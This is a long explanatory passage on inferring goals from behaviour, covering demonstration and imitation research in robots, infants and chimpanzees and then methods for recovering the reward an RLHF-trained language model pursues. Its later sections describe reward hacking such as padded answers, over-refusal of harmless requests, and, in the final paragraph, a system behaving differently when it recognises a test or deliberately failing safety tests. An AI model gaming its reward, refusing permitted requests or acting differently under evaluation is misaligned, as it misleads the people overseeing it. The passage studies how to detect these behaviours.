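Demonstrators can also supply the missing evidence on purpose. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give the example of a cook who makes a point of washing her hands after touching raw chicken, so that a beginner can see that it matters. Their model starts with an observer who assumes the demonstrator is simply doing the task, and who uses Bayesian IRL to form a belief P(R | j) in the reward R after seeing the trajectory j. A demonstrator who wants to convey R then chooses j with probability

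P_show(j | R) = P(R | j)^α / Σ P(R | j′)^α

where the sum runs over all the trajectories she could show. A higher α means that she more reliably picks the most informative one.

The best demonstration depends on what the observer knows. The table shows each jar learner's belief in "open the jar" after each of three possible demonstrations, with values from the earlier worked example.

| Demonstration | Learner that understands heat | Learner that doesn't |
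|---|---|---|
| Heat the lid, then twist | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Heat the lid, then stop | 0.001 | 0.07 |
| Twist the cold lid | 0.05 | 0.86 |

With α = 1, a teacher who assumes her observer understands heat will heat the lid and then twist it 93 per cent of the time. If the observer doesn't understand heat, this demonstration misleads it. She would convey the goal better by twisting the cold lid, even though this usually fails to open the jar. The observer would then know what she wanted but would still have to learn how to achieve it.

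**How people show a task.** In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 59 people moved across a grid towards one of three goals. Some were paid for reaching the goal, and others for how well a partner later did after seeing their moves. The second group more often chose a path that made the goal clear early on, even though arriving at the goal would have been enough to identify it. On average, they chose such a path in 1.82 of the three trials scored for each goal, compared with 1.05 for the first group.

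In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid where each of three colours of tile was either safe or cost two points. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were demonstrating it went out of their way to visit different safe colours, and often stepped back and forth between them. The demonstrators revisited squares an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for people doing the task, but lost no more points. Their extra steps were meant to inform the observer, though they would look pointless to a learner that considered only the goal square. A standard IRL algorithm recovered the true rewards better from the demonstrations than from the efficient routes, even though it did not account for teaching.

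A learner could go further and assume that the demonstrator chose her actions to inform it. Children, for example, imitate more of a person's actions when she signals that she is teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens if this assumption is wrong.

They use the example of a robot that must learn whether people may walk on the grass. Suppose a path over the grass and a paved path are equally short. Someone who is simply walking takes the grass path half the time if it is allowed and never if it is forbidden. A learner that starts out undecided and sees her on the paved path should believe that the grass is forbidden with probability 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67.

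A teacher would usually walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. With α = 2, Ho and colleagues' formula gives this a probability of 0.9. If the woman was merely walking and had no preference, she was equally likely to choose the grass or the pavement. A learner that expects a lesson therefore treats her choice of the pavement as much stronger evidence that the grass is forbidden, and its belief that this is so rises to 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91.

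The opposite mistake is safer. Write U for how well the person and the learner do together, H₀ for someone who is merely acting, H₁ for a teacher, and R₀ and R₁ for the learners that expect each of them. Milli and Dragan prove that

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first and last steps hold because each learner does as well as any learner could with the person it expects. The middle step holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with the learner R₀ as someone who isn't trying to teach it. A learner that wrongly expects a lesson therefore never does better than one that fails to notice a lesson.

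Milli and Dragan then tested both learners on the human data from the coloured-tile experiment. As predicted, using the learner designed for teaching on people who were just doing the task gave significantly worse results than using the learner designed for ordinary behaviour on people who were teaching. But even when people were trying to teach, the learner designed for teaching did slightly worse than the other, although the difference was not statistically significant. The theory assumes that the learner has the right model of how people teach, but people differ in how much they adapt their behaviour to an observer.

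Estimating how much each person was teaching did not help. Milli and Dragan found that a model can get better at predicting people's actions but worse at inferring their goals, because the inference depends on how the probability of an action differs between goals. For instance, if a model underestimates the probability of taking a path by the same factor under every goal, it predicts badly, but the error doesn't affect what it infers about the goal when someone takes that path. They suggest that building simpler robots that are easier to teach may be better than giving robots more elaborate assumptions about teachers.

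## Copying steps without knowing their purpose

Copying is often a sensible fallback when a learner can't work out what a step is for, and it doesn't require a theory of the demonstrator's goals or beliefs. But the learner can end up in situations the demonstrations never covered, respond to the wrong cue, or keep repeating a step that achieves nothing.

### Small errors in a long task

A behavioural clone trains on situations the demonstrator got into, but has to act in situations it got itself into. After one slip it may be somewhere the demonstrator never was, where it is more likely to slip again. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose the clone makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the demonstrator's situations, and no step can cost more than 1. Over T steps, its total cost can exceed the demonstrator's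 by as much as

ε T²

If each mistake affected only its own step, the excess would be at most εT.

If a clone makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps and never recovers, it spends an average of 0.5 steps off course in a 10-step task and 37 in a 100-step task. Making the task ten times as long therefore increases the number of steps off course by a factor of about 70.

One remedy is to ask the demonstrator for help in the situations the clone reaches. In DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, the learner runs its own policy, the expert says what she would have done at each point, and the learner adds her answers to its training data. The excess cost then grows only in proportion to T, provided that the expert could recover from a single mistake without much loss. The drawback is that she has to stay available after the demonstrations are over.

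Another remedy is to make fewer decisions. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had a two-armed robot predict a block of actions at a time, which leaves fewer points where an error can start to grow.

Theorists have also revised the T² bound. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a clone trained with a suitable loss does not necessarily require more demonstrations for longer tasks, as long as neither the total reward at stake nor the complexity of the policy grows with the length. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a smooth, deterministic clone's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. The two results are compatible because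 a robot that chooses from a continuous range of commands will almost never match the expert's command exactly. In their 2025 survey, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis still count the shift between training situations and real ones among the field's longstanding challenges.

### Matching the whole pattern of behaviour

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), had the learner match where the demonstrator spends her time as well as what she does there. The quantity to match is the *occupancy measure*,

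ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) Σₜ βᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

which is the discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship algorithm matched only the totals of listed features, whereas GAIL needs no list.

It trains two networks against each other. The *discriminator*, D(s, a), estimates the probability that a state and action came from the learner and not from the demonstrations. The policy receives the reward −log D(s, a), so it earns more when the discriminator takes its behaviour for the demonstrator's. Together they solve

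min over π, max over D:  E_learner[log D] + E_demonstrator[log(1 − D)] − λ H(π)

where H(π) is the causal entropy from the maximum-entropy methods and λ sets its weight.

In the jar example, the demonstrator never twists a cold lid. If the learner does, the discriminator soon assigns that state-action pair a D close to 1, which makes the reward close to zero. Heating the lid as often as the demonstrator does gives D = 0.5 and a reward of 0.69. The learner therefore picks up the heating step without learning what it is for. Unlike a clone, it also has an incentive to return to states the demonstrator visited after a slip, because every step elsewhere gets almost no reward.

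Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. It reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance in almost every test, often with very few demonstrations, though plain cloning did better on a simple reaching task. GAIL needs a lot of practice in the environment, which is expensive on a real robot and impossible if a mistake breaks something.

### Copying the wrong cue

Giving an imitation learner more information can make it perform worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A learner trained with the dashboard in view may learn to brake when the light is on, whereas one trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on the road and learns to brake for pedestrians.

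A simple example shows why a learner can easily learn to rely on the light. Suppose a recording has 1,000 steps, and the driver brakes ten times for ten steps each. The rule "repeat the last action" is wrong only at the 20 steps where braking starts or stops, so it is right 98 per cent of the time. But a car that follows this rule and starts without braking will never brake.

In the hospital example, the learner lacked a fact that the doctors had. Here the learner has all the information the driver used, plus an effect of her actions that it mistakes for their cause.

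De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem by giving clones the expert's previous action as an extra input. In Atari games, for instance, they printed it on the screen as a number. These clones predicted the expert's choices in recordings not used for training at least as well as clones without the extra input, but scored worse when playing. Accuracy on such recordings is the usual check on a trained network, so this check can favour the clone that plays worse.

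Their fix has two stages. The learner first trains one network to imitate the expert under many different *masks*, each of which hides some of the input variables. Each mask is a hypothesis about which variables the expert responds to, and n variables give 2ⁿ masks. For images, another network first compresses each image into a small number of variables. The learner can't tell from the recordings which mask is right, so in the second stage it intervenes. It can ask the expert what she would do in situations where the masked policies disagree, or run the policies and see which score well. The second option requires a score for the task, which an imitator often lacks.

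Later methods try to avoid the intervention. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, train the clone's internal features so that a second network can recover no more about the previous action from them than is needed to predict the next one. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) hides whole objects at random during training, so that the clone can't rely on just one. Both methods make the clone less likely to rely mainly on a false cue, but neither tests whether the remaining cues are the ones the expert used.

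### Infants and the head-operated lamp

In a psychology experiment by Meltzoff, an adult switched on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. A week later, about two-thirds of the 14-month-olds who had watched did the same, although using a hand would have been easier. None of the infants in a control group tried it.

Gergely, Bekkering and Király asked in 2002 whether the infants were taking the adult's circumstances into account. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) describes their experiment. For one group, the adult pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. For the other, her hands were free. When her hands were free, 69 per cent of infants copied the head touch, compared with 21 per cent when her hands were occupied.

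The proposed explanation, *rational imitation*, resembles inverse planning. If an adult used her head when her hands were free, using the head may offer some advantage. An infant with free hands can ignore the method if the adult used her head only because her hands were busy. All the infants also pressed the lamp with their hands, so those who copied the adult used their heads in addition to their hands.

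Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suggested that the tightly wrapped blanket had simply distracted the infants. They repeated both conditions and added two more.

| Adult's hands | What else the infants saw | Infants who copied the head touch |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Blanket loose on her shoulders | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Occupied | Blanket wrapped tightly just before the demonstration | 4 of 14 (29%) |
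| Occupied | Blanket wrapped tightly from the start of a five-minute warm-up | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Free | Loose blanket, and two red smiley faces on the table | 8 of 15 (53%) |

Rational imitation predicts little copying in the third row because the adult's hands were busy throughout. But once the infants were used to the blanket, they copied as often as when her hands were free. The smiley-face result is weaker evidence because it did not differ significantly from either original condition. Beisert and colleagues say their findings rule out the rational account, which is a strong conclusion to draw mainly from one group of 15 infants.

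A third explanation is that infants copy movements that match their own. Infants usually lean on their hands when they bend towards the lamp, as the adult did when her hands were free. Heimann and colleagues describe experiments by Paulus and others that support this. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, argue that those results have other explanations. Matching posture also can't explain the result in the third row of the table, because the adult's hands were under the blanket.

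Heimann and colleagues ran two studies with 63 infants in total and found no significant difference in copying between visible and covered hands. Half of the infants in the first study and 42 per cent in the second copied the head touch from memory. But the adult gave no sign of being cold, so the infants had less reason to think that her hands were busy. Other experiments have replicated the original difference. The difference seems to depend on details of the demonstration, and it remains unclear whether infants reason about the adult's options at all.

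### Opaque and transparent boxes

The effect of causal knowledge is clearer when the experimenter controls what the observer can see. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, used a puzzle box with a hole in the top and another in the front. A person poked a stick into the top hole and then used it to pull a reward out of the front. The stick in the top hole only hit a barrier, which observers could see when the box was transparent but not when it was opaque.

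Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda tried both versions. The table gives the median share of stick insertions that went into the useless top hole.

| Order | Opaque box | Transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque first | 59% | 6% |
| Transparent first | 8% | 0% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless step when they couldn't see what it did and mostly skipped it when they could. Those that started with the transparent box kept skipping it with the opaque one, so they seem to have remembered what they learned about the mechanism. In separate tests, the same animals usually chose a rake that could reach food over one that couldn't, and usually avoided a rake blocked by a clear barrier. They therefore knew enough to see that the top hole was useless.

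The chimpanzees copied how the demonstrator opened the front door. Those that saw her lift it did the same in a median of 96 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for those that saw her slide it. With the stick, they may have copied only where to poke and worked out the rest themselves, because poking sticks into holes comes naturally to chimpanzees.

Sixteen children, mostly three and four years old, copied the useless step with both boxes. Children in a pilot study had told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying, so in the main study she told the children to do whatever they thought necessary and left the room before they started.

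### Why people copy useless steps

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) named this habit in *The hidden structure of overimitation*. They first trained children aged three to five to spot pointless actions, such as stroking a jar with a feather before taking a toy out of it. The children then watched an adult operate new objects and still copied her pointless actions, even when told to do only what was necessary. Lyons and colleagues concluded that the children had come to believe the actions mattered. Lyons, Damrosch and colleagues later called this *automatic causal encoding*: a child who sees an adult deliberately act on a new object may treat every action as part of how the object works. This is usually a good guess when the mechanism is opaque.

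Frick, Schleihauf and colleagues (2021), in *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children*, looked for features of a demonstration that encourage the mistake. They asked 131 French and German children aged nine and ten to get a small bucket out of a bottle. After trying, the children watched a video of an adult who first did something useless, then bent a pipe-cleaner into a hook, which solves the problem. Depending on the version, the useless step was either making a loop at the other end of the same pipe-cleaner or laying a piece of string around the bottle.

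The estimated probability of copying the useless step was 74 per cent with one tool and 50 per cent with two. It was also higher for children who had failed at their first attempt (73 per cent) than for those who had succeeded (51 per cent). One interpretation is that children who see a tool do something useful assume that everything else done with it is useful too. However, the useless action also differed between the one-tool and two-tool conditions. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that the loop resembled the hook and that some children may have taken it for a handle, which would have given them a reason to make it.

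Mistaken beliefs can't explain all copying. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) used simple, familiar objects. In one task, an adult unclipped a box, tapped the lid twice and took out a toy duck. Ninety-four children aged five to eight copied many such taps and strokes, including ones they later rated as silly. The older children copied more from a person in the room than from a video, which suggests a social motive, such as wanting to be like that person or get on with them.

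Adults show a similar gap between what they know and what they copy. In McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook (2012), *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, people watched demonstrations of a puzzle box, some of which included five useless actions. Participants copied an average of 3.7 of these actions when every demonstration included them, 2.8 when three out of four did, and 1.0 when half did. The experimenters then told the three-out-of-four group that they were preparing for the next participant, and asked the group to check whether a second box contained its reward. Once these people believed the experiment was over, their average fell to 0.5 or less, so most of them evidently knew a shorter way.

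That points to social pressure, but *Social Learning in the Real-World* (Whiten, Allan and colleagues, 2016) found that people copied without it. The researchers disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo, where one of them posed as a visitor and operated it as others approached. Most children and adults copied all the useless steps, although nobody was teaching them and they didn't know they were in an experiment. The results may differ because McGuigan's participants had watched one demonstration without the useless actions, whereas the zoo visitors had watched the long version.

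A third explanation is that children treat the extra steps as conventions. Froese and Leavens (2014), in *The direct perception hypothesis*, point out that someone who doesn't know a custom can't work it out from physics, so they can learn it only by copying it closely. In studies they cite, children said things like "I had to do it how they showed me" and protested when someone else left out a step. The children protested even after seeing that the shorter version worked. Another of their examples fits this explanation less well. A three-year-old who watched someone twist a useless pin 16 times then twisted it 161 times, which neither copied the custom accurately nor completed the task.

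These explanations can all be true of different children, or of one child on different occasions. They matter for a machine because they imply different consequences for leaving a step out. The box stays shut if the missing step is part of the mechanism, but if the step is only a custom, the box still opens and someone objects to the omission.

### Weighing outcomes and teaching

A learner can estimate which steps are needed instead of copying everything or only what it understands. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011), in *Children's imitation of causal action sequences is influenced by statistical and pedagogical evidence*, built a Bayesian model of such a learner. Its hypotheses are the different parts of a sequence that might cause the outcome, and each demonstration, successful or not, changes their probabilities. The model also allows for a knowledgeable teacher who chooses informative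 demonstrations.

They tested it on preschool children, who watched an adult perform several three-step sequences on a toy, some of which made it play music. When the pattern of successes suggested that fewer steps were enough, children often performed a shorter sequence, sometimes one they had never seen on its own. In a second experiment, an adult showed children the same evidence but claimed either to know how the toy worked or not to know. Children copied the full sequence more often when she presented herself as a knowledgeable teacher.

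A simplified calculation shows why this is reasonable. Suppose an adult knocks on a toy and then pulls a handle, and music plays. Before watching, the child thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the knock matters. An adult who is experimenting might include an unnecessary knock half the time, so the child's probability should rise to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33. A teacher who knows the toy might include an unnecessary knock only one time in twenty, so the probability should rise to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.83. A child who mistakes the first adult for a teacher will therefore be far too confident that the knock matters, which is the danger described in the previous section.

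### When to keep an unexplained step

Probabilities like these can be turned into a decision. Let p be the probability that a step matters, L the average loss from leaving it out if it does, and c the cost of doing it. The learner should keep the step if

p × L > c

In the jar example, an open jar gives a reward of 10 and heating the lid subtracts 1. If heating matters, it raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.8, so skipping it loses an expected 0.6 × 10 = 6. The learner should therefore heat the lid if p, its probability that heating matters, is more than 1/6, or about 0.17. The uninformed learner was certain that heat made no difference, so its p was 0. If it had allowed a one-in-five chance that the woman knew something it didn't, it would have kept the step and usually opened the jar.

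Suppose the learner sets p at 0.3 and has a spare jar. It can test whether heating matters by twisting the lid cold. Assume that a cold lid opens 20 per cent of the time if heating matters, and that any lid, cold or warm, opens 80 per cent of the time if it doesn't.

| Result of the cold twist | Chance of this result | p afterwards | p × L | Decision for the next jar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lid opens | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.58 | Skip the heating |
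| The lid stays shut | 0.38 | 0.63 | 3.8 | Heat the lid |

Before the trial, p × L was 1.8, so the learner would have heated every lid. The trial saves it an average of 0.26 on each later jar. If it had to run the trial on a jar that somebody needed, it would lose 0.8 on average and recover that after four more jars. One trial can still mislead the learner, because a cold lid sometimes opens by luck. With a mechanism that never works by luck, such as the child-safe cap, a single success without the step would prove the step unnecessary.

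A trial is much less informative when the harm from skipping a step is rare or delayed. For the cook who washes her hands after touching raw chicken, suppose that, if washing matters, skipping it makes someone ill at one meal in 50, with a loss of 1,000. Then L is 20, and if the effort of washing counts as a loss of 1, the step is worth keeping unless p falls below 0.05. One meal without washing or illness lowers p only from 0.30 to 0.296. It would take 104 such meals to bring p below 0.05, and if washing does matter, there is an 88 per cent chance that somebody would fall ill during that many meals. The learner should keep the step or look for other evidence, such as an explanation from the cook.

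Finding out whether a step is a custom takes a different kind of trial. A child who opens the box without tapping twice on the lid still gets the toy duck, so she learns that the taps aren't needed to get it. To find out whether the taps matter to other people, she has to leave them out while someone is watching.

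## Inferring what an AI system is pursuing from its behaviour

The earlier sections described machines that infer a person's goal by watching her. The same methods also work when an AI system is the demonstrator and people, or another program, infer its objective. Developers rarely write down a language model's objective in full. They often train the model by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The resulting objective may differ from what anyone intended.

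### A model's answers as demonstrations

When a language model answers a single prompt, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. The exchange then ends, so the observer needs no model of the dynamics. This removes the difficulty that misled the jar learner.

Much of what a model writes reflects its original training on ordinary text, so researchers compare its answers before and after RLHF. They give both versions the same prompt and treat the later version's answer as the preferred one. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, score an answer o as θ · φ(o). Here φ(o) is a list of numbers taken from the language model's own representation of the text, and θ holds the weights to be inferred. If o⁺ comes from the later version and o⁻ from the earlier one, then

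P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ · [φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)]))

This is the Boltzmann rule for a choice between two options. For example, if each insult lowers the reward by 2 and α is 1, the probability of choosing a polite answer over an otherwise identical one that contains a single insult is 0.88.

The "preferred" answer is just the one the later version wrote, and nobody chose between the two. The inferred reward can therefore also reflect side effects of training, such as a change in style.

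### The Alignment Auditor

Bou and colleagues tested their method on models whose objective they had chosen. They trained language models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters to avoid toxic text, using an existing toxicity classifier as the reward. Each model added about 20 tokens, or pieces of words, to each prompt from a public collection. The method then inferred a posterior over the weights, approximating it with a separate bell curve for each weight.

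The inferred reward identified the trained version's text in 75 per cent of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, and in 77 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Given one toxic and one non-toxic text, it scored the non-toxic one higher 83 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 92 per cent for the larger. In a second test, where the known objective was a reward model for helpfulness, it identified the trained version's text in about 73 per cent of pairs at both sizes.

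To reduce the ambiguity, Bou and colleagues split the data into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measure the width of the posterior by the sum of the log variances of the weights. For Llama-3.2-1B, this sum was −196 with one round and −897 with five, although accuracy on pairs was almost the same (76.0 and 75.2 per cent). They treat a steady fall in the sum as evidence that fewer rewards fit the behaviour, and a rise as a sign that the data conflict.

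However, the width has to fall in this model whatever the data. The best-fitting bell curve for each weight satisfies

1/σ²_new = 1/σ²_old + E[ Σ α² (Δφ)² P(1 − P) ]

where Δφ is the difference between the two answers on that feature, P is the probability from the formula above, the sum runs over the round's pairs and E averages over the posterior. The last term cannot be negative, so the variance cannot grow. The posterior would narrow even if a coin decided which answer in each pair counted as preferred. Its width therefore reflects how many comparisons the observer has seen, and is poor evidence that the inferred reward is right.

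The next check looks for inputs on which the reward is unreliable. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to detect the affected outputs. The variance of the inferred reward ranked a marked output above a clean one 86 to 88 per cent of the time, whereas the toxicity classifier's score did so only 55 to 58 per cent of the time. The variance also rose almost in step with a text's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. Much of that follows from the formula for the variance,

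Var[R(o)] = Σ σⱼ² φⱼ(o)²

because the features are scaled to average zero, so unusual texts have larger values of φⱼ². The check is useful as an alarm for unfamiliar text, but it would miss familiar text that the reward scores wrongly.

The last check is to train the original model on the inferred reward. With the first-round reward, the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently, and toxicity fell about as much as when it was trained on the classifier's own reward. This is the strongest evidence in the audit because training produces new text, which exposes flaws that may not show up in the recorded pairs. It still shows only that the inferred reward leads to similar behaviour, and several different rewards could do that.

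### Learning from the hardest comparisons

Most pairs are easy, and many different rewards rank them correctly. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts more emphasis on "failures", the pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. A second set of weights is trained only on failures, for which R(o⁺) must exceed R(o⁻) by M_fail, a larger margin than the usual M. The method begins with the clearest errors and moves on to subtler ones.

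Patel and colleagues prove that the stricter margins shrink the set of acceptable rewards. But any reward that meets the old margins also meets the new ones if it is multiplied by M_fail/M, and this scaling does not change how answers are ranked. The proof therefore does not show that the stricter margins reduce ambiguity about preferences, and the case for the method rests on the experiments.

The experiments used four models of 135 to 410 million parameters, 20,000 pairs for each model family, and the same kind of toxicity classifier as the known objective. One version of the method finds failures from the reward's own scores, and the other also uses toxicity labels. The table gives the maximum-entropy results for Pythia-410M. Its last column shows the distance between the inferred and known rewards after removing differences of scale and starting point.

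| Method | Accuracy of ranking (AUC, 1 is perfect) | Distance from the known reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failures found with toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failures found without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The version without labels was the best classifier, but its reward was the furthest from the known one. Patel and colleagues write that this version recovered the reward most faithfully, but their own figures contradict that. The version with labels came closer than standard IRL, but an auditor who doesn't know the objective wouldn't know to label toxicity.

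Retraining a 360-million-parameter model cut its rate of toxic output to about 6 per cent with a failure-aware reward, 9 per cent with a standard IRL reward and 4 per cent with the classifier. Every method does worse when few pairs in the data contrast a toxic text with a non-toxic one, and failure-aware IRL can then do slightly worse than standard IRL.

### Finding exploited flaws in a reward

A language model can learn to exploit flaws in its reward model during training, which is called *reward hacking*. For instance, if the reward model tends to score long answers highly, the language model may learn to pad its answers. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to recover the reward from how training changed the language model's behaviour, and then find the parts of the reward that reflect such flaws.

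Their method assumes that RLHF made each answer more or less common according to its reward:

π_after(o | prompt) ∝ π_before(o | prompt) × exp(R(prompt, o)/β)

where β now measures how strongly training kept the model close to its earlier behaviour. Suppose training leaves the probability of a short answer unchanged and multiplies that of a long one by four. The long answer's reward must then be higher by β ln 4, or about 1.4β. The rewards of answers to different prompts cannot be compared in this way, because the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 varies from prompt to prompt.

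A network learns R by picking out the trained model's answer from a set that also contains four answers from the earlier version:

P(answer i is the trained model's) = exp(Rᵢ) / Σ exp(Rⱼ)

This *contrastive* task avoids having to sum over every possible answer.

Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B separately with five existing reward models and compared each reward model with the reward they recovered, finding rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. They also retrained the original model on each recovered reward and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the model trained on the known reward. The retrained models won 46 to 49 per cent of the comparisons, where 50 would mean no difference.

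Direct preference optimisation, which trains on the same pairs without a separate reward, reproduced the behaviour slightly better, with a win rate of 49.6 per cent against 48.1. An explicit reward is therefore unnecessary for copying the trained model, but it has the advantage that people can examine its components.

Beigi and colleagues use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites another network's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large set. The reward is then approximately a sum of feature contributions, R ≈ Σ ωᵢ fᵢ + c, where fᵢ is how active feature i is and ωᵢ is its weight. They then take a small set of answers known to exploit a flaw and flag a feature as suspect if its average contribution on those answers is positive and more than two standard deviations above normal.

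For the preference for long answers, this identified 22 features, including ones for restating points and adding unnecessary caveats. The suspect part of the reward distinguished exploitative answers from others with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for a simple rule based on length and 0.5 for guessing. In another test, on models trained to be harmless, penalising the suspect features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8 to 91.2 per cent.

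These results are useful for flaws that someone has already noticed. The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of a flaw, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use against unanticipated ones.

### How far the known objectives test the method

| Method | Models | Known objective | What the inferred reward achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Auditor | 70 million to 8 billion parameters | A toxicity classifier, and a reward model for helpfulness | Identified the trained model's text in 77% and 73% of pairs at the largest size |
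| Failure-aware IRL | 135 to 410 million parameters | A toxicity classifier | Cut toxic output to 6% in retraining, against 4% with the classifier |
| IR3 | Mainly 7 billion parameters | Five reward models | Rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 |

All of these models are small by 2026 standards, and the toxicity tests cover one narrow trait. All three methods also compare a model with an earlier version of itself, so they can't detect a tendency that both versions share. Outsiders often can't obtain the earlier version.

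The tests also treat the training reward as the right answer. But a model trained to avoid toxic text might instead have learned to avoid only certain words, or controversial subjects in general. An inferred reward that captured this would match the training reward less well, and the test would count the difference as an error. These experiments therefore show that an observer can partly recover the reward a model was trained on, but they are weaker evidence about what the model learned to pursue.

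Longer tasks would bring back the earlier difficulties. If an AI agent runs a series of commands on a computer, the observer has to know what each command does, and an important step may look pointless until much later.

### Using internal probes to separate goals from beliefs

A system that does the wrong thing may have the wrong goal, or the right goal and false beliefs about its surroundings. To infer a person's beliefs with the earlier method, researchers had to observe her doing tasks with known rewards. With an AI system, they can also look for beliefs in the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while it runs. To do this, they can train a *probe*, a small separate network that reads some fact from the activations.

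Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used behaviour to assess whether GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model from OpenAI, was pursuing a goal. The model received a text grid showing the walls and a goal square, and moved one step at a time. Its moves were less accurate on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model's choices did not depend on the grid's orientation.

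Arghal and colleagues also tested how the model responded to objects that only looked relevant. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. It wasted few moves overall, but three-quarters of those went towards the key. In a third set of grids, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up that key 67 per cent of the time. If it took the other route in all the remaining runs, the key's reward would be about 0.7 under the Boltzmann rule with α at 1. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress, as in games, and did not always set this association aside in favour of the stated goal.

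In the main test, a probe predicted what was in a square from the model's activations and the square's coordinates. It was right about 70 to 75 per cent of the time. On average, it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was worse at finding walls. Arghal and colleagues then checked whether each of the model's moves would have been the best one on the map the probe produced.

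On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the probe's map. An observer who saw only the moves might have attributed these mistakes to a weak or different goal, but the probe's map suggests that many came from an imprecise picture of the grid. Some of the matches are probably coincidence, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good. The real grid also explained the model's moves slightly better overall, with about 87 per cent of them best on the real grid and 82.5 per cent best on the probe's map. Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal raised the figure for the probe's map above that for the real grid, but it also made matches easier to get.

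Arghal and colleagues also used probes to predict the model's next moves. The best probe predicted the first move correctly 42 per cent of the time from activations recorded before the model reasoned about the grid, and 66 per cent of the time from those recorded afterwards. Accuracy in decoding the map fell from 75 to 60 per cent after the reasoning. They interpret these changes as a shift from representing the surroundings to choosing the next action.

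A probe can find information that the model does not use. To test for this, the researchers replaced activations with ones from a grid where the model or the goal had moved. The model's behaviour did not change when they replaced activations in a single layer at the positions the probes had read. It changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, at certain other positions. They therefore describe the causal link as an open problem.

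The prompt also told the model where to go, so the experiment tested whether probes help explain how the model pursues a known goal, not whether they can discover an unknown one.

### When the inferred goal is wrong

A system may pursue one goal in the situations an observer has seen and another elsewhere. Suppose it behaves differently on one prompt in 1,000. An observer who tries 500 random prompts has a 61 per cent chance of missing every such case, and with 3,000 prompts the chance is still 5 per cent. More prompts won't help if the system can recognise a test. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with harmful goals could behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when that served those goals. If such a system and a harmless one would act identically in every test, the results don't change the observer's odds of facing one rather than the other.

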